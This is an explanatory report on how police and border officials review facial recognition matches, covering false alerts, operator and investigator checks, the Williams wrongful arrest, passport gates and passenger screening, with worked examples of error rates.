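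False alerts are also different from stops of the wrong person. Four of the Met's ten false alerts led to no stop. If officers receive a correct alert but approach the wrong person in a crowd, that does not count as a false alert. An alert can also match the right person to an outdated record. Fussey and Murray found that the software flagged some people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser offences that would probably not have put them on the watchlist.

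Alerts that officers dismiss are the hardest to classify, because nobody checks the person's identity. If a force records them all as false, it will count some correct alerts as machine errors. If it leaves them out, its figures won't show how often officers had to correct the machine.

Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* deals with part of this problem by separating confirmed alerts from unconfirmed ones and recording what officers did. Four city-centre deployments between 19 December 2025 and 9 January 2026 produced 40 alerts, of which the force classed 39 as confirmed true and one as unconfirmed true. Officers made an arrest after 13 of them, took some other action after 13 and took no action after 13. The register does not give reasons for inaction, such as officers losing the person or judging a stop unnecessary.

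### What an operator changes

An example with invented numbers shows how review affects stops. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of those 20 and raises one false alert for every 10,000 other people, so it produces about 18 true alerts and 10 false ones. An operator then dismisses half of the false alerts and a tenth of the true ones, and officers stop everyone else who was flagged.

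| Outcome | No review | With the operator |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist stopped | 18 | 16.2 |
| Other people stopped by mistake | 10 | 5 |
| People on the watchlist missed | 2 | 3.8 |
| Share of stops that are correct | 64% | 76% |

The operator prevents five mistaken stops but lets about two people on the watchlist go. Many forces would accept that trade-off. Catching half of the false alerts is also realistic, since officers in the London trials managed roughly that at best.

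The share of stops that are correct depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist walk past. If only two walked past instead of 20, the software would produce about 1.8 true alerts and still 10 false ones. Only 15% of stops would be correct without review, and 24% with it.

The operator contributes much less when the software is more accurate. At the Met's recent rate of about one false alert per 300,000 faces, the same 100,000 people would produce a third of a false alert on average. An operator who dismissed alerts at the same rates would prevent about one mistaken stop for every 600,000 people who passed, but would also dismiss correct alerts for about 11 people on the watchlist. Dismissing alerts would make sense only if the operator rejected far fewer correct ones, or if the force considered a mistaken stop much worse than a missed person.

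How much harm a mistaken stop does depends partly on the officers. A short conversation does less harm than half an hour of questioning and a threat of arrest. For a force with very accurate software, improving how officers handle a doubtful match may therefore protect people more than asking the operator to reject more alerts.

### Why Essex Police paused

Results from one force may not apply to another that uses different software or settings. Essex Police paused its live deployments after finding "potential accuracy and bias risks", according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a post by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. The force paused them before the ICO audited it, and in March 2026 the ICO was still working with the force on the problem.

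The regulator did not publish the test results, so it is unclear whether the software missed too many people, raised too many false alerts, or performed differently for different groups. An officer reviewing alerts can dismiss a false one, but can't correct a system that detects people on the watchlist more reliably in one ethnic group than in another. Even if every alert were correct, wanted people from the first group would still be more likely to be stopped.

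Arrest figures do not settle the question either. Statewatch cites a Guardian report that Essex scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 19,000 faces, compared with about one for every 3,000 at the Met. Essex may have missed more people, but it may also have used different watchlists or worked in places where fewer wanted people walked past.

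### When the officer chooses the face

A live camera scans everyone who passes, but with officer-initiated facial recognition, an officer decides whose face to check, photographs that person with a phone and searches police databases for a match. The officer then decides what to do with the result.

Officers typically use these searches when someone refuses to give a name or seems to have given a false one (Wilding and Dathan, 2026, *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*). A search can spare someone a trip to a police station and can identify people who cannot speak. The government factsheet describes how officers identified a badly injured man this way and could then give the ambulance service his medication details.

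Phone searches are spreading beyond South Wales and Gwent. Merseyside Police had put the technology on 125 officers' phones by November 2025, and officers could use it only after other reasonable methods had failed. West Midlands Police runs similar searches with images from officers' body-worn cameras. The Home Office told Wilding and Dathan that it had no plans for a national rollout.

Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on whom officers in South Wales chose to scan. The data, published in November 2026, came from a freedom of information request by Big Brother Watch. In 2025, officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, including two under ten. In more than half the cases, they suspected the person of a crime, being unlawfully at large or breaching bail. About one scan in ten was of a suspected missing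 person.

People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned but about 7% of the local population, so they were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned. Officers do not meet a random sample of residents, so population may be a poor comparison. But people from ethnic minorities also made up only 11% of arrests in the area. If scans had matched that share, officers would have scanned about 30 people from ethnic minorities, rather than about 65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although arrests are an imperfect benchmark because they also depend on whom officers choose to stop.

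South Wales Police accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality". It said that the number of searches was small, that the technology was new, and that supervisors and the wider force scrutinised its use. It promised to keep reviewing its approach with independent advisory groups and external panels.

This disparity arises before the software compares any faces, so a more accurate algorithm would not remove it. Supervisors also need to examine why officers chose each person, including those whose searches found nothing, because reviewing only the matches would not reveal the disparity. When a search produced a match, officers made an arrest in 48% of cases and took no further action in a third. The published figures do not include how many matches were wrong.

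## From a database match to an arrest

An officer who searches a database from a phone usually has the person in front of them. In a retrospective search, the operator passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer before anyone meets the suspect.

The operator knows how hard it was to choose the face, while the investigator knows more about the case, such as where the crime happened and who else might have done it. A sound decision to arrest needs both kinds of knowledge, but the investigator can easily receive the match without hearing about the operator's doubts.

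### What the operator passes on

Under the Metropolitan Police's policy document *Retrospective Facial Recognition*, due for review in March 2027, operators see the candidate faces in ranked order with their similarity scores. They must not assume that a highly ranked face is the right one, and must judge each candidate for themselves. If an operator accepts a candidate, the force calls it a "viable match".

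The operator then writes a match report, listing the features that look similar in the two images, such as the hairline, the ears or a scar. The operator also confirms that they considered image quality, lighting and the time between the photographs, and notes which of these mattered.

A standard notice goes to the investigator with the report. It says that the operator believes the two images show a "good likeness", that this is not an expert comparison, and that the operator will not provide a witness statement. It also makes the investigator responsible for following all viable lines of enquiry.

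This is much better than sending the investigator only a name. But the notice uses the same wording for every match, whether the operator was nearly certain or only just persuaded. Suppose an operator thinks one match is 95% likely to be right and another 55%. An investigator who reads "good likeness" on both might treat each as about 75% likely, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. The report may mention poor lighting, but it doesn't have to include the operator's confidence or the number of other faces that looked plausible.

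The required contents also leave out the similarity score. That may be wise, since scores made people in the experiments more certain without helping them catch errors. The operator's hesitation is more useful to an investigator, because if two candidates looked equally likely, at least one was the wrong person.

Some of the Met's rules make it easier to accept a match than to reject one. Before rejecting a match because of a problem such as poor lighting, an operator should consider asking a colleague for a second opinion. The instructions for match reports include no such step before accepting one. Investigators who decide to take no further action must record their reasons. They must also be able to justify an arrest, but the notice doesn't require them to record why they relied on the match.

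These rules help to stop officers from neglecting good leads, but seeking second opinions only on rejections would also let more lookalikes through. Suppose operators were as accurate as Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers, and a second person independently reviewed every rejection and could reverse it. The share of true matches accepted would rise from 67% to 89%, and the share of the closest lookalikes accepted would rise from 21% to 38%. The real effect should be smaller, because the Met's rule covers only some rejections and operators only have to consider a second opinion.

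A search can also produce a lead in a different case. The Met keeps probe images of unidentified people from unsolved crimes, and runs most new searches against these as well as against its custody photographs. It does this even when officers are trying to identify a missing person or someone found unresponsive, but not when they are looking for a victim or a witness. This could solve old crimes, but each extra image adds a chance of a false match.

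### Intelligence, evidence and grounds for arrest

British police treat a facial recognition match as intelligence, not evidence. An operator's match does not meet the official rules for identification evidence, so it cannot serve as proof of who was in the image. A match counts as intelligence whether it has a 99% or a 30% chance of being right, so the label does not show how reliable it is.

The label does not rule out an arrest either. Police in England and Wales can arrest someone if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion and the arrest is necessary. Reasonable suspicion requires much less than proof. Under the Met's policy, a constable who receives a viable match is "entitled to consider" whether it gives them those grounds. The policy compares this to an officer recognising a suspect from a description. It suggests other steps short of action, such as checking police records, looking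 for corroboration in the case file or making local enquiries.

In November 2026, police inspectors said a match "required" further enquiries before officers took enforcement action. Under the Met's less strict wording, the investigator decides how much checking is enough in each case.

Expert help may come too late to prevent a wrongful arrest. The Met can provide a facial comparison that meets the standard for evidence, but the policy describes this as a service available after charge. By then, a wrongly matched person may have spent a night in a cell. Forensic examiners are scarce and their work is slow, so they could not check every match. A force could still ask for their opinion before arresting someone whom it suspects mainly because of the match.

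### What the inspectors found

The inspectors work for His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which examines police forces in England and Wales. The Home Office requested their inspection of retrospective searches because the National Physical Laboratory had found bias in the national database's software, as *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* explains. The inspection also covered the National Crime Agency.

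*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports the inspectorate's figures. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. The number of searches is 15% higher than POST's count for 2024, though the two counts may not cover the same systems.

The 74% figure counts every search that returned someone, even a stranger, so it is not a success rate. Suppose the software finds 99% of the people who are in the database. If 70% of the people police search for are there, and 16% of the other searches return a stranger, then about 74% of all searches return someone. The right person is among the results in 94% of those. The total would also be about 74% if only 20% of the people were in the database and 68% of the other searches returned a stranger, but then the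 right person would be among the results in only 27% of the searches that returned someone. The true share could be anywhere between 27% and 94%, or outside that range, and police could narrow it down only by recording which leads turned out to be right.

Bot Mutiny, summarising a Guardian article, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". The inspectors also found that some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

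Words such as "some" and "a small number" show that these failures happen, but not how often. Even a low rate would affect many people, because about 215,600 searches returned a possible match. If officers acted without enough checking after one in 1,000 of those, they would do so more than 200 times a year.

A clearer warning might help investigators who do not know what a match means. It is less likely to help those who know but trust the match anyway, just as the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study often accepted wrong labels despite a warning.

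Pete Fussey, who observed the Met's early live trials, said that meaningful human scrutiny of AI is a legal requirement, yet the inspectors had found investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value. An investigator may reasonably believe that the operator has already scrutinised the match, while the operator may pass on a doubtful match because the investigator is supposed to check it. A weak match can then go through both stages without either of them testing it properly.

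The inspectors also found that police do not always log their use of retrospective searches, according to CaraComp. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that people could therefore become suspects without knowing why. If a search was not logged, a force also cannot trace a wrongful arrest back to it, which makes it harder to learn from the mistake. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said the police remained committed to using it responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

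### Audits of the paperwork

The ICO reached similar conclusions about record-keeping and supervision after auditing five police forces. In a report published in August 2026, it found that forces complied better with data protection law when using live facial recognition than when running retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. One likely reason is that a live deployment takes place in public, with a written application and a commander in charge, whereas officers can run a retrospective search from a desk on any day.

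Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. Each force received about 21 recommendations on average. The audits tested whether forces handled personal data lawfully, not how often operators confirmed the wrong face, so a force could follow every recommendation and still have inaccurate reviewers.

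According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), New York's police also had gaps in their oversight of about 26,000 searches. About a third of these, or roughly 8,700, reportedly lacked a supervisor's check.

These searches may still have produced correct matches, and a supervisor's check does not rule out a wrong one. To find out what the checks achieve, an auditor would have to compare how often leads proved wrong with and without them. Even that comparison could mislead if supervisors skipped the easy cases. A missing check is still a serious failure, because the department cannot show that anyone applied the safeguard it relies on.

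### How one match led to a wrongful arrest

The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 shows how several people in turn can fail to catch a wrong match. In October 2018, someone stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. The shop's camera recorded a man in a baseball cap, and the state police searched a database with a still from the footage.

Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2024 that the software ranked an old driving licence photograph of Williams ninth. The examiner decided that he was the best match and sent his name to the Detroit police. The examiner's report warned that it was only an investigative lead and did not give the police enough grounds for an arrest.

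A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six photographs and showed the line-up to a security contractor for the shop. She had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft in person, and she picked Williams. Police obtained a warrant, arrested him outside his home in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to demonstrate that it was someone else.

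| Check | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Quality of the probe image | The examiner searched with a dim still of a man in a cap |
| Review of the candidate list | The examiner chose an innocent man whom the software had ranked ninth |
| Warning on the report | The detective moved on to a line-up instead of first finding other evidence against Williams |
| Line-up | The contractor had seen only the footage, so she could add no memory of the thief |
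| Warrant | A magistrate approved the arrest |
| Comparison with the living person | Detectives made it only after the arrest |

The county prosecutor apologised in 2020 and accepted that the police investigation did not justify the case against Williams. Williams sued the city in 2021, alleging, among other things, that the detective's warrant request left out facts that would have cast doubt on the identification. The two sides settled in June 2024, so no court decided whether this allegation was true.

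Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone based on a facial recognition match alone. They also may not arrest someone because a witness picked them from a line-up that followed directly from a match. Police need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they can hold a line-up.

A single case cannot show how common such arrests are. Williams's case also involved older software and a poor image, and a modern algorithm might have ranked him lower or left him out. But a better algorithm would not solve the problem with the line-up, because when it returns the wrong person, that person is likely to look even more like the culprit.

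### Why the witness adds so little

A face-matching algorithm and a witness asked to confirm its match both respond to how the person looks, so the same resemblance can mislead them both. The witness's confirmation may therefore strengthen the case less than agreement between two independent sources usually would.

A likelihood ratio measures how much a witness's choice should count:

likelihood ratio = chance of picking the suspect if guilty / chance of picking the suspect if innocent

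Suppose a witness would pick the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If police suspected an innocent person for some reason unrelated to their face, the witness might pick that person 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 60/5, or 12, so the witness's choice strongly supports the suspect's guilt. Now suppose the software chose the suspect from millions of people because of a close resemblance to the culprit. If that suspect is innocent, the witness might still pick them 40% of the time. The ratio falls to 60/40, or 1.5, so the witness's choice is very weak evidence of guilt.

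The effect on the case depends on how likely the match was to be right beforehand. In the earlier example of reviewers who examined only the top face, 76% of confirmed matches were right when half of the people searched for were in the database, but only 26% were right when a tenth were. The table uses the invented ratios above to show how these chances change after a witness picks the suspect.

| Chance that the match is right | After a pick with a ratio of 12 | After a pick with a ratio of 1.5 |
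|---|---|---|
| 76% | 97% | 83% |
| 26% | 81% | 35% |

An investigator who treated the witness as fully independent would think the second match was 81% likely to be right, when the real chance was 35%. The suspect would probably still be innocent, even though the software had found a match, an operator had confirmed it and a witness had chosen the same person.

The exact numbers are invented, but experiments support the general pattern. Volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues were nearly eight times as likely to accept the correct face as to accept a stranger's from the easiest group, but only about three times as likely when the stranger was among the closest lookalikes. The volunteers had both photographs in front of them, whereas a witness has to rely on memory.

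In a 2013 meta-analysis of line-up experiments, Ryan Fitzgerald and colleagues found that witnesses picked innocent suspects more often when the other people in the line-up looked less like the suspect. This is a particular danger after a database search. If police choose the other faces to fit a rough description, such as a heavy man in his thirties, the software's candidate may be the only one who closely resembles the culprit.

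Official rules in England and Wales reduce this danger by requiring a line-up to include at least eight other people who resemble the suspect as far as possible. Police could go further and choose faces that match the probe image as closely as the suspect's does. If a witness had a 40% chance of picking someone from six equally close lookalikes, each would have about a 7% chance of being picked. Even if the harder line-up cut the chance of picking a real culprit from 60% to 45%, a guilty suspect would be nearly 7 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, instead of 1.5 times.

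If the police took the lookalikes from the same candidate list, one of them might be the real culprit, and they would then count a correct identification as a mistake. They would need lookalikes whom they could rule out for other reasons, such as people who were in prison at the time of the crime.

A witness who has only watched the footage, like the contractor in Detroit, can give another opinion on the same picture that the software and the examiner used, but not an eyewitness account of the crime. That opinion may have some value if the witness is good with faces.

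### Evidence the search did not use

The best corroboration comes from facts that have nothing to do with the suspect's appearance. Location is a good example, because software that searches a national database does not use information about where people were at the time of the crime. Suppose phone records would place the culprit near the scene in 90% of cases, but a random lookalike from elsewhere in the country in only 1%, a ratio of 90 to 1. If a match had a 26% chance of being right, phone records that placed the suspect near the scene would raise it to about 97%. If they placed the suspect somewhere else, it would fall to about 3%.

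An investigator who checked the records before arresting anyone would protect an innocent person and save police time. The records would be less useful if the suspect lived or worked near the scene, because an innocent person might be there anyway.

Some facts that seem to corroborate a match add almost nothing to it. The Police National Database contains photographs taken on arrest, so nearly everyone a search returns has an arrest record. An investigator who finds that the suspect has been arrested before learns little more than that the person was in the database. A similar build, age or hairstyle may also add little, because the operator could already see some of these features in the images.

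The investigator also has to look for evidence that the match is wrong. The Met's policy allows for this in principle, stating that an investigation may "support or undermine" a match. But people who start with a name may look mainly for facts that fit it. Before making enquiries, the investigator could write down what would rule the suspect out, as a simple precaution.

### What the government proposes

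The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, sets out plans for a law on facial recognition and similar technologies. It follows a public consultation that closed in February. The law would give police and other public bodies specific powers and duties, and would create an independent body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards. In a press release the same day, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government promised "tough new safeguards".

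The inspectors also want a clearer law. They found that no comprehensive legal framework governs the technology, which makes it harder for forces to understand the lawful basis for retrospective searches and the safeguards the public needs.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks which safeguards Parliament will write into the law itself and which will go into a code of practice. He also asks who will decide whether each technology works well enough, what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice, and whether the new body will have enough resources. He expects the details in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he made his statement on 17 November.

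The answers to Webster's questions will affect how people review matches, though the questions do not address this directly. Parliament could require independent evidence before an arrest, as the Detroit settlement does. It could put that requirement in a code, or leave the decision to each force's policy and each investigator's judgement. The new body could check whether operators and investigators recorded their reasons. To judge whether those reasons were good, it would also need to know how each case turned out.

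Kathryn Stone, the inspector who commented on the findings, said that forces must show that decisions are "still subject to human judgment". A legal duty that required only human judgment would not have protected Williams, because an examiner chose his face, a contractor picked him from a line-up, a detective asked for a warrant and a magistrate approved it.

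## Border gates, passport desks and automated risk flags

Robert Williams could compare his face with the image of the thief only after his arrest. At a border, the traveller is present with a passport, so the faces can be compared before any arrest. The harder problem is checking so many people, almost all of them honest, when officers have little time for each one.

Border agencies divide the work between officials and machines in three main ways. At an automated gate, the machine admits most travellers by itself and officers handle the rest. At a passport desk, an officer compares each traveller with a photograph, sometimes with a machine's help. With automated risk flags, software selects people based on their travel or immigration records, and an official decides what to do about each one.

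### Who watches a passport gate

*An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022) examined how Border Force ran its gates between June 2020 and January 2021. The pandemic prevented Neal's inspectors from observing the gates in detail, so they relied on documents, data and interviews. In May 2023 the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration sent inspectors to watch the gates in use at Heathrow, Luton and Stansted.

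Border Force gives its officers three roles. A roving officer watches the queue for vulnerable or suspicious travellers, a monitoring officer supervises the gates on a screen, and a referrals officer questions the people the gates reject.

The monitoring officer oversees the travellers whom the machine accepts. The main tasks that Neal lists do not include comparing faces, so nobody has the job of spotting an impostor whom the software accepts. The officer makes sure that only one person enters a gate at a time, responds to watchlist matches and reports faults. At sites with five gates or fewer, the officer also checks that children are travelling with an adult.

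Until 2017 each monitoring officer watched up to five gates. Border Force then raised the limit to ten by automating more of the decisions. In its own evaluation, Border Force described this as "doing less with each gate so that more gates can be monitored concurrently". Frontex, the EU's border agency, had advised in 2015 that one operator should watch no more than seven gates on arrivals or ten on departures. It based this advice on member states' experience, not on a count of errors that operators missed.

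Frontex also recommended limiting officers to 30 minutes at the screen when travellers arrive continuously. Border Force's procedures set the same limit, or an hour if necessary. Officers told Neal that they sometimes worked for two or three hours, and one said that there was "not a lot" to do except look at the screen. The Home Office accepted his recommendation to enforce the one-hour limit, reissued its instructions and considered the matter closed. In 2023, inspectors found monitoring officers at Stansted on duty for an hour and 45 minutes. The Home Office accepted the recommendation again in its response.

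### A rare wrong acceptance and a visible rejection

When a gate rejects a traveller, the doors stay shut and an officer knows whom to question. A traveller accepted by mistake walks through like everybody else, and an officer looking for the error would have to find one person among hundreds of thousands.

Suppose a million people use the gates, 100 of them are impostors, and the machine accepts one of the 100. The number of honest people it rejects depends on the software. Border Force aimed to keep all referrals below 8%, and according to its guidance, up to 75% of rejections were due to facial recognition failure. These figures suggest that older gates might have rejected up to 6% of travellers because facial recognition failed. A Home Office document that Neal saw gave a rate below 0.1% for a planned upgrade.

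| Outcome | 6% of honest travellers rejected | 0.1% of honest travellers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Honest travellers accepted | about 940,000 | about 999,000 |
| Impostors accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Honest travellers sent to the desk | about 60,000 | about 1,000 |
| Impostors sent to the desk | 99 | 99 |
| Honest travellers per impostor at the desk | about 600 | about 10 |

Asking an officer to check by eye every traveller the gates accept would achieve little. If ten gates each admitted someone every 20 seconds, the officer would have two seconds per face. Even with the accuracy that passport staff achieved in the test described below, officers would wrongly stop more than 56,000 honest travellers to have an 86% chance of catching one impostor.

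An officer at the desk with the same accuracy would let in about 14 of the 99 impostors. Most of the impostors who get through in this example are therefore let in by a person after the machine has rejected them. An agency in this position would gain more from improving checks at the desk than from giving the monitoring officer more faces to check. Better software would also make the desk officer's job easier, because people miss more impostors when impostors are rare, and the upgrade would make them much more common among the travellers sent to the desk.

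The number of impostors in the example is invented. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* notes that the true number is unknown. The machine's error rate is also uncertain. The Home Office did not give Neal any document showing the error rates at the threshold then in use, unchanged since 2013. The document on the upgrade gave a false acceptance rate of "around 0.01% (1 in 100,000 imposter attempts)", but 0.01% is one in 10,000. Neither figure would necessarily apply to an impostor who had chosen a passport because its photograph looked like them.

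Border Force records control breaches, in which a gate lets someone through in error. Neal counted 60 since 2018, most of them caused by gate failures. But staff can only record a breach that somebody notices, so the low number is weak evidence of how many impostors the software accepted. The other figures in the inspection, such as queue times, the share of passengers using the gates and the time gates were in service, do not measure this.

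### What happens at the referrals desk

Border Force tells referrals officers to always assume that a traveller may be an impostor. This is a sensible precaution against the habit of expecting a match, but it is hard to maintain when most referrals have nothing to do with faces. In 2023 the inspectors found that gates at Luton and Stansted were rejecting many EU citizens because of out-of-date immigration records. Some had since received permission to live in the UK. Stansted had six referrals officers on duty to handle the number of referrals.

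These officers can also check travellers with Imposter Detection Equipment, a camera at the desk that compares the traveller with the document. Officers told Neal that they used it regularly and found it valuable. The inspectors in 2023 saw nobody use it at the three airports, and suggested that the large number of records cases might be the reason. An officer who does not use it has to judge the face without a usable result from the machine, much like the students who saw an "unresolved" label in the experiments by Fysh and Bindemann.

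Taking a new photograph at the passport desk in better light can clear an honest traveller who was badly positioned at the gate, but it also gives an impostor another chance to pass. If the desk and the gate use similar software, a lookalike whom the gate narrowly rejected may be accepted at the desk. The officer should therefore treat a match at the desk as one piece of evidence and still question the traveller.

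Managers have also lost information that would help them judge how well the desk works. Before Border Force changed its computer system in 2021, local teams received a breakdown of rejections that included the number of failed face checks. The new system shows the referrals officer a reason code for each traveller, but managers told the inspectors that they now receive only total numbers of passengers and referrals. They cannot tell from these totals whether a rise in referrals comes from impostors, bad lighting or old records.

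### Passport officers tested at work

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office during normal working hours. These officers issue passports rather than guard a border, but they routinely compare people with their photographs. They averaged more than eight years' experience, and nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature.

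In the main test, 34 students acted as applicants and approached 30 officers at their desks. Each student handed over a card with a code number. The officer typed in the number, and a laptop showed a photograph for ten seconds. About half of the photographs showed the student and the rest showed someone else. The students could not see the screen and did not know which photograph would appear, so their behaviour could not reveal whether the photograph matched.

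The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. These rates give a d′ of about 2.6 and a criterion of about −0.24, which indicates a slight bias towards accepting people. The officers' sensitivity was higher than that of the untrained volunteers in most of the studies described earlier, but those studies used different faces. The officers' test was also easy, because the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had to choose each fraudulent one from a group of 17 students of the same sex.

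Two years later, the researchers followed up with a photo-only test. They asked 27 officers and 38 students to compare new pictures with the two-year-old ones and with images from official identity documents. Together, the groups correctly judged 71% of same-person pairs and 89% of different-person pairs. With older photographs, people mostly erred by rejecting the genuine holder.

The officers took longer to decide than the students but did not score significantly higher overall. They also did no better than the general public on a standard test, averaging 79% against 81%. Length of service was not significantly linked to accuracy in any of the three tests. Some officers made no errors, while others scored below 70%, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff for their ability with faces.

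This is better evidence about passport desks than most laboratory studies provide, because working officers judged people standing in front of them. But the officers could not do other parts of their job, such as questioning applicants or examining documents, and they had no help from a machine. About half the applicants were impostors, a far higher share than officers would see at a border.

### Who can overrule a mismatch in the United States

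The US Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2022) reported that Customs and Border Protection officers sent about 23,000 travellers aged 14 or over to a second inspection between May 2019 and September 2021 because their faces did not match their documents. It also reported that face comparison identified 39 impostors at airports over about the same period. If all 39 were among the travellers referred, there was one known impostor for about every 590 referrals.

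CBP then removed its officers' power to override a mismatch for anyone aged 14 or over. The system now requires a second inspection and alerts a supervisor. By contrast, Frontex says that at some European gates the officer on watch can admit a traveller who has failed the face check.

Nearly all the travellers delayed by CBP's rule are honest. A referral brings another officer and more evidence to the case, and an honest traveller usually loses only time. On these figures, referring everyone is worthwhile if admitting one impostor would be worse than delaying about 590 honest people. A border agency could reasonably take that view, but refusing entry to everyone referred would be much harder to justify.

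The benefit also depends on the second officer. Biometric Update's *Inspector general finds CBP let migrants enter US with fake ID documents* describes a later audit that found uneven training and limits in the equipment for spotting false documents. The auditors mainly criticised CBP for having no reliable, recurring programme to keep its officers proficient.

The Transportation Security Administration, which runs security checks at US airports, leaves its officers more discretion. When its cameras cannot match a passenger to an identity document, an officer checks the passenger's identity by hand. This suits a checkpoint where most passengers are flying domestically, but the decision then depends on an officer comparing faces unaided, which people find difficult.

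Published counts of impostors vary widely. Gilmer's *Facial Scans Catch ‘Impostors’ at Border as Agencies Embrace Use* quotes an official who put the total at more than 1,000 since 2018, with the "vast majority" at the Mexican border. Identity Week's trade article *CBP doubles down on seamless global entry* reports 22,000 "positive interceptions". The counts cover different places and periods, and the trade article does not explain how U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) counted an interception. A rising total could reflect more fraud, better detection or more cameras. More data should follow from CBP's final rule, *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), which sets out a face comparison process for foreigners entering and leaving the country.

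### The EU's Entry/Exit System

The Entry/Exit System records when short-stay visitors from outside the EU enter and leave the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. It replaces passport stamps. It began operating on 12 October 2025, with a phased introduction planned to finish on 10 April 2026. Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024), in *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*, listed it as still under development.

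On a traveller's first visit, officers create a file with the traveller's facial image. They also take fingerprints from visitors who do not need a visa, except young children. Visa holders normally gave theirs when they applied. On later visits, the officer or a self-service machine can compare the traveller's face with the stored image.

If the comparison fails, the 2017 regulation that set up the system lets border officers search its records with the traveller's fingerprints, alone or with the facial image. This can show whether the person already has a file, perhaps under another name. The officer can also send the traveller for a more detailed check. Frontex notes that under EU law a failed match does not by itself make a passport invalid for crossing the border.

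Fingerprints are useful here because they do not depend on how someone looks. They can still match after a traveller has aged or grown a beard, and a lookalike's will not match. The first registration remains a weak point. If an officer accepts an impostor then, the system will store the impostor's own face and fingerprints under the false name, and later checks will match. A fingerprint search could expose the fraud only if the impostor already had a record under another name.

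### Live cameras at Holyhead

Face recognition at a port can also be used to search for particular people without checking passports. Ferries from Dublin arrive at Holyhead in Wales, and travellers between Ireland and the UK do not go through routine immigration control. The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches* reports that the Home Office chose the port after intelligence showed people using this route to return in breach of deportation orders.

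The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) reports that Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, ran the deployments. The department's *Operation Centron DPIA*, a data protection assessment, describes a pilot that focused on people the UK had previously deported. The department's *Equality Impact Assessment* states that an officer makes the final decision on whether two images match.

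The table combines the rows of the updated log that the Home Office published. The threshold was 0.64 throughout.

| Dates | Faces scanned | Largest watchlist | Alerts | Arrests or other disposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 November 2025 | 2,038 | 1,942 | 0 | 0 |
| 27–29 November 2025 | 5,474 | 4,868 | 2 | 1 |
| 24–26 February 2026 | 2,752 | 6,535 | 0 | 2 |

The first deployment covered ten sailings with one camera. It produced no alerts, which could mean that nobody on the watchlist was on board or that the camera missed them. The 2,038 faces are also too few to show that the false alert rate is low. Both alerts from late November are logged as correct. Officers therefore had only two matches to review and no false ones to catch, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about human review.

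On two occasions in February, the log records an intervention and an arrest or other disposal, but no alert. Officers may have found these people by other means, or someone may have filled in the log wrongly. If the people were on the watchlist and had walked past the camera, the system missed them, and the Home Office should count these misses as errors. The log does not provide enough detail to tell which of these happened.

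The Detail puts the cost of the six days in November at £50,000, or £25,000 per alert. That is a lot to spend on finding two people, although a small pilot usually costs more per day than a permanent system. The Home Office told The Detail that the technology was essential to "safeguarding the integrity of the UK's immigration system".

### How passenger records produce a hit

Airlines give European governments passenger information before a flight leaves. Yang and colleagues explain that a passenger name record contains booking details such as the itinerary, the ticket and the name of the person who booked it. A national Passenger Information Unit automatically screens these records against watchlists and profiles of suspicious travel.

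When a passenger matches a watchlist entry, the reviewer has to decide whether they are the wanted person or only share a name, and a date of birth or passport number can often settle this. A profile hit means only that someone's travel fits a pattern, such as an unusual route with a ticket bought at the last minute. There may be no record that proves the hit right or wrong, so the reviewer has to judge whether the pattern is suspicious in this passenger's case.

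Most hits will be wrong if the people sought are rare. Suppose ten passengers in a million are involved in serious crime, and a profile flags nine of them along with one in 1,000 of the others. The unit would receive nine correct hits and about 1,000 wrong ones. A reviewer who wrongly cleared even a few of the nine would undo much of the system's value, while one who forwarded every hit would expose about 1,000 innocent people to further investigation.

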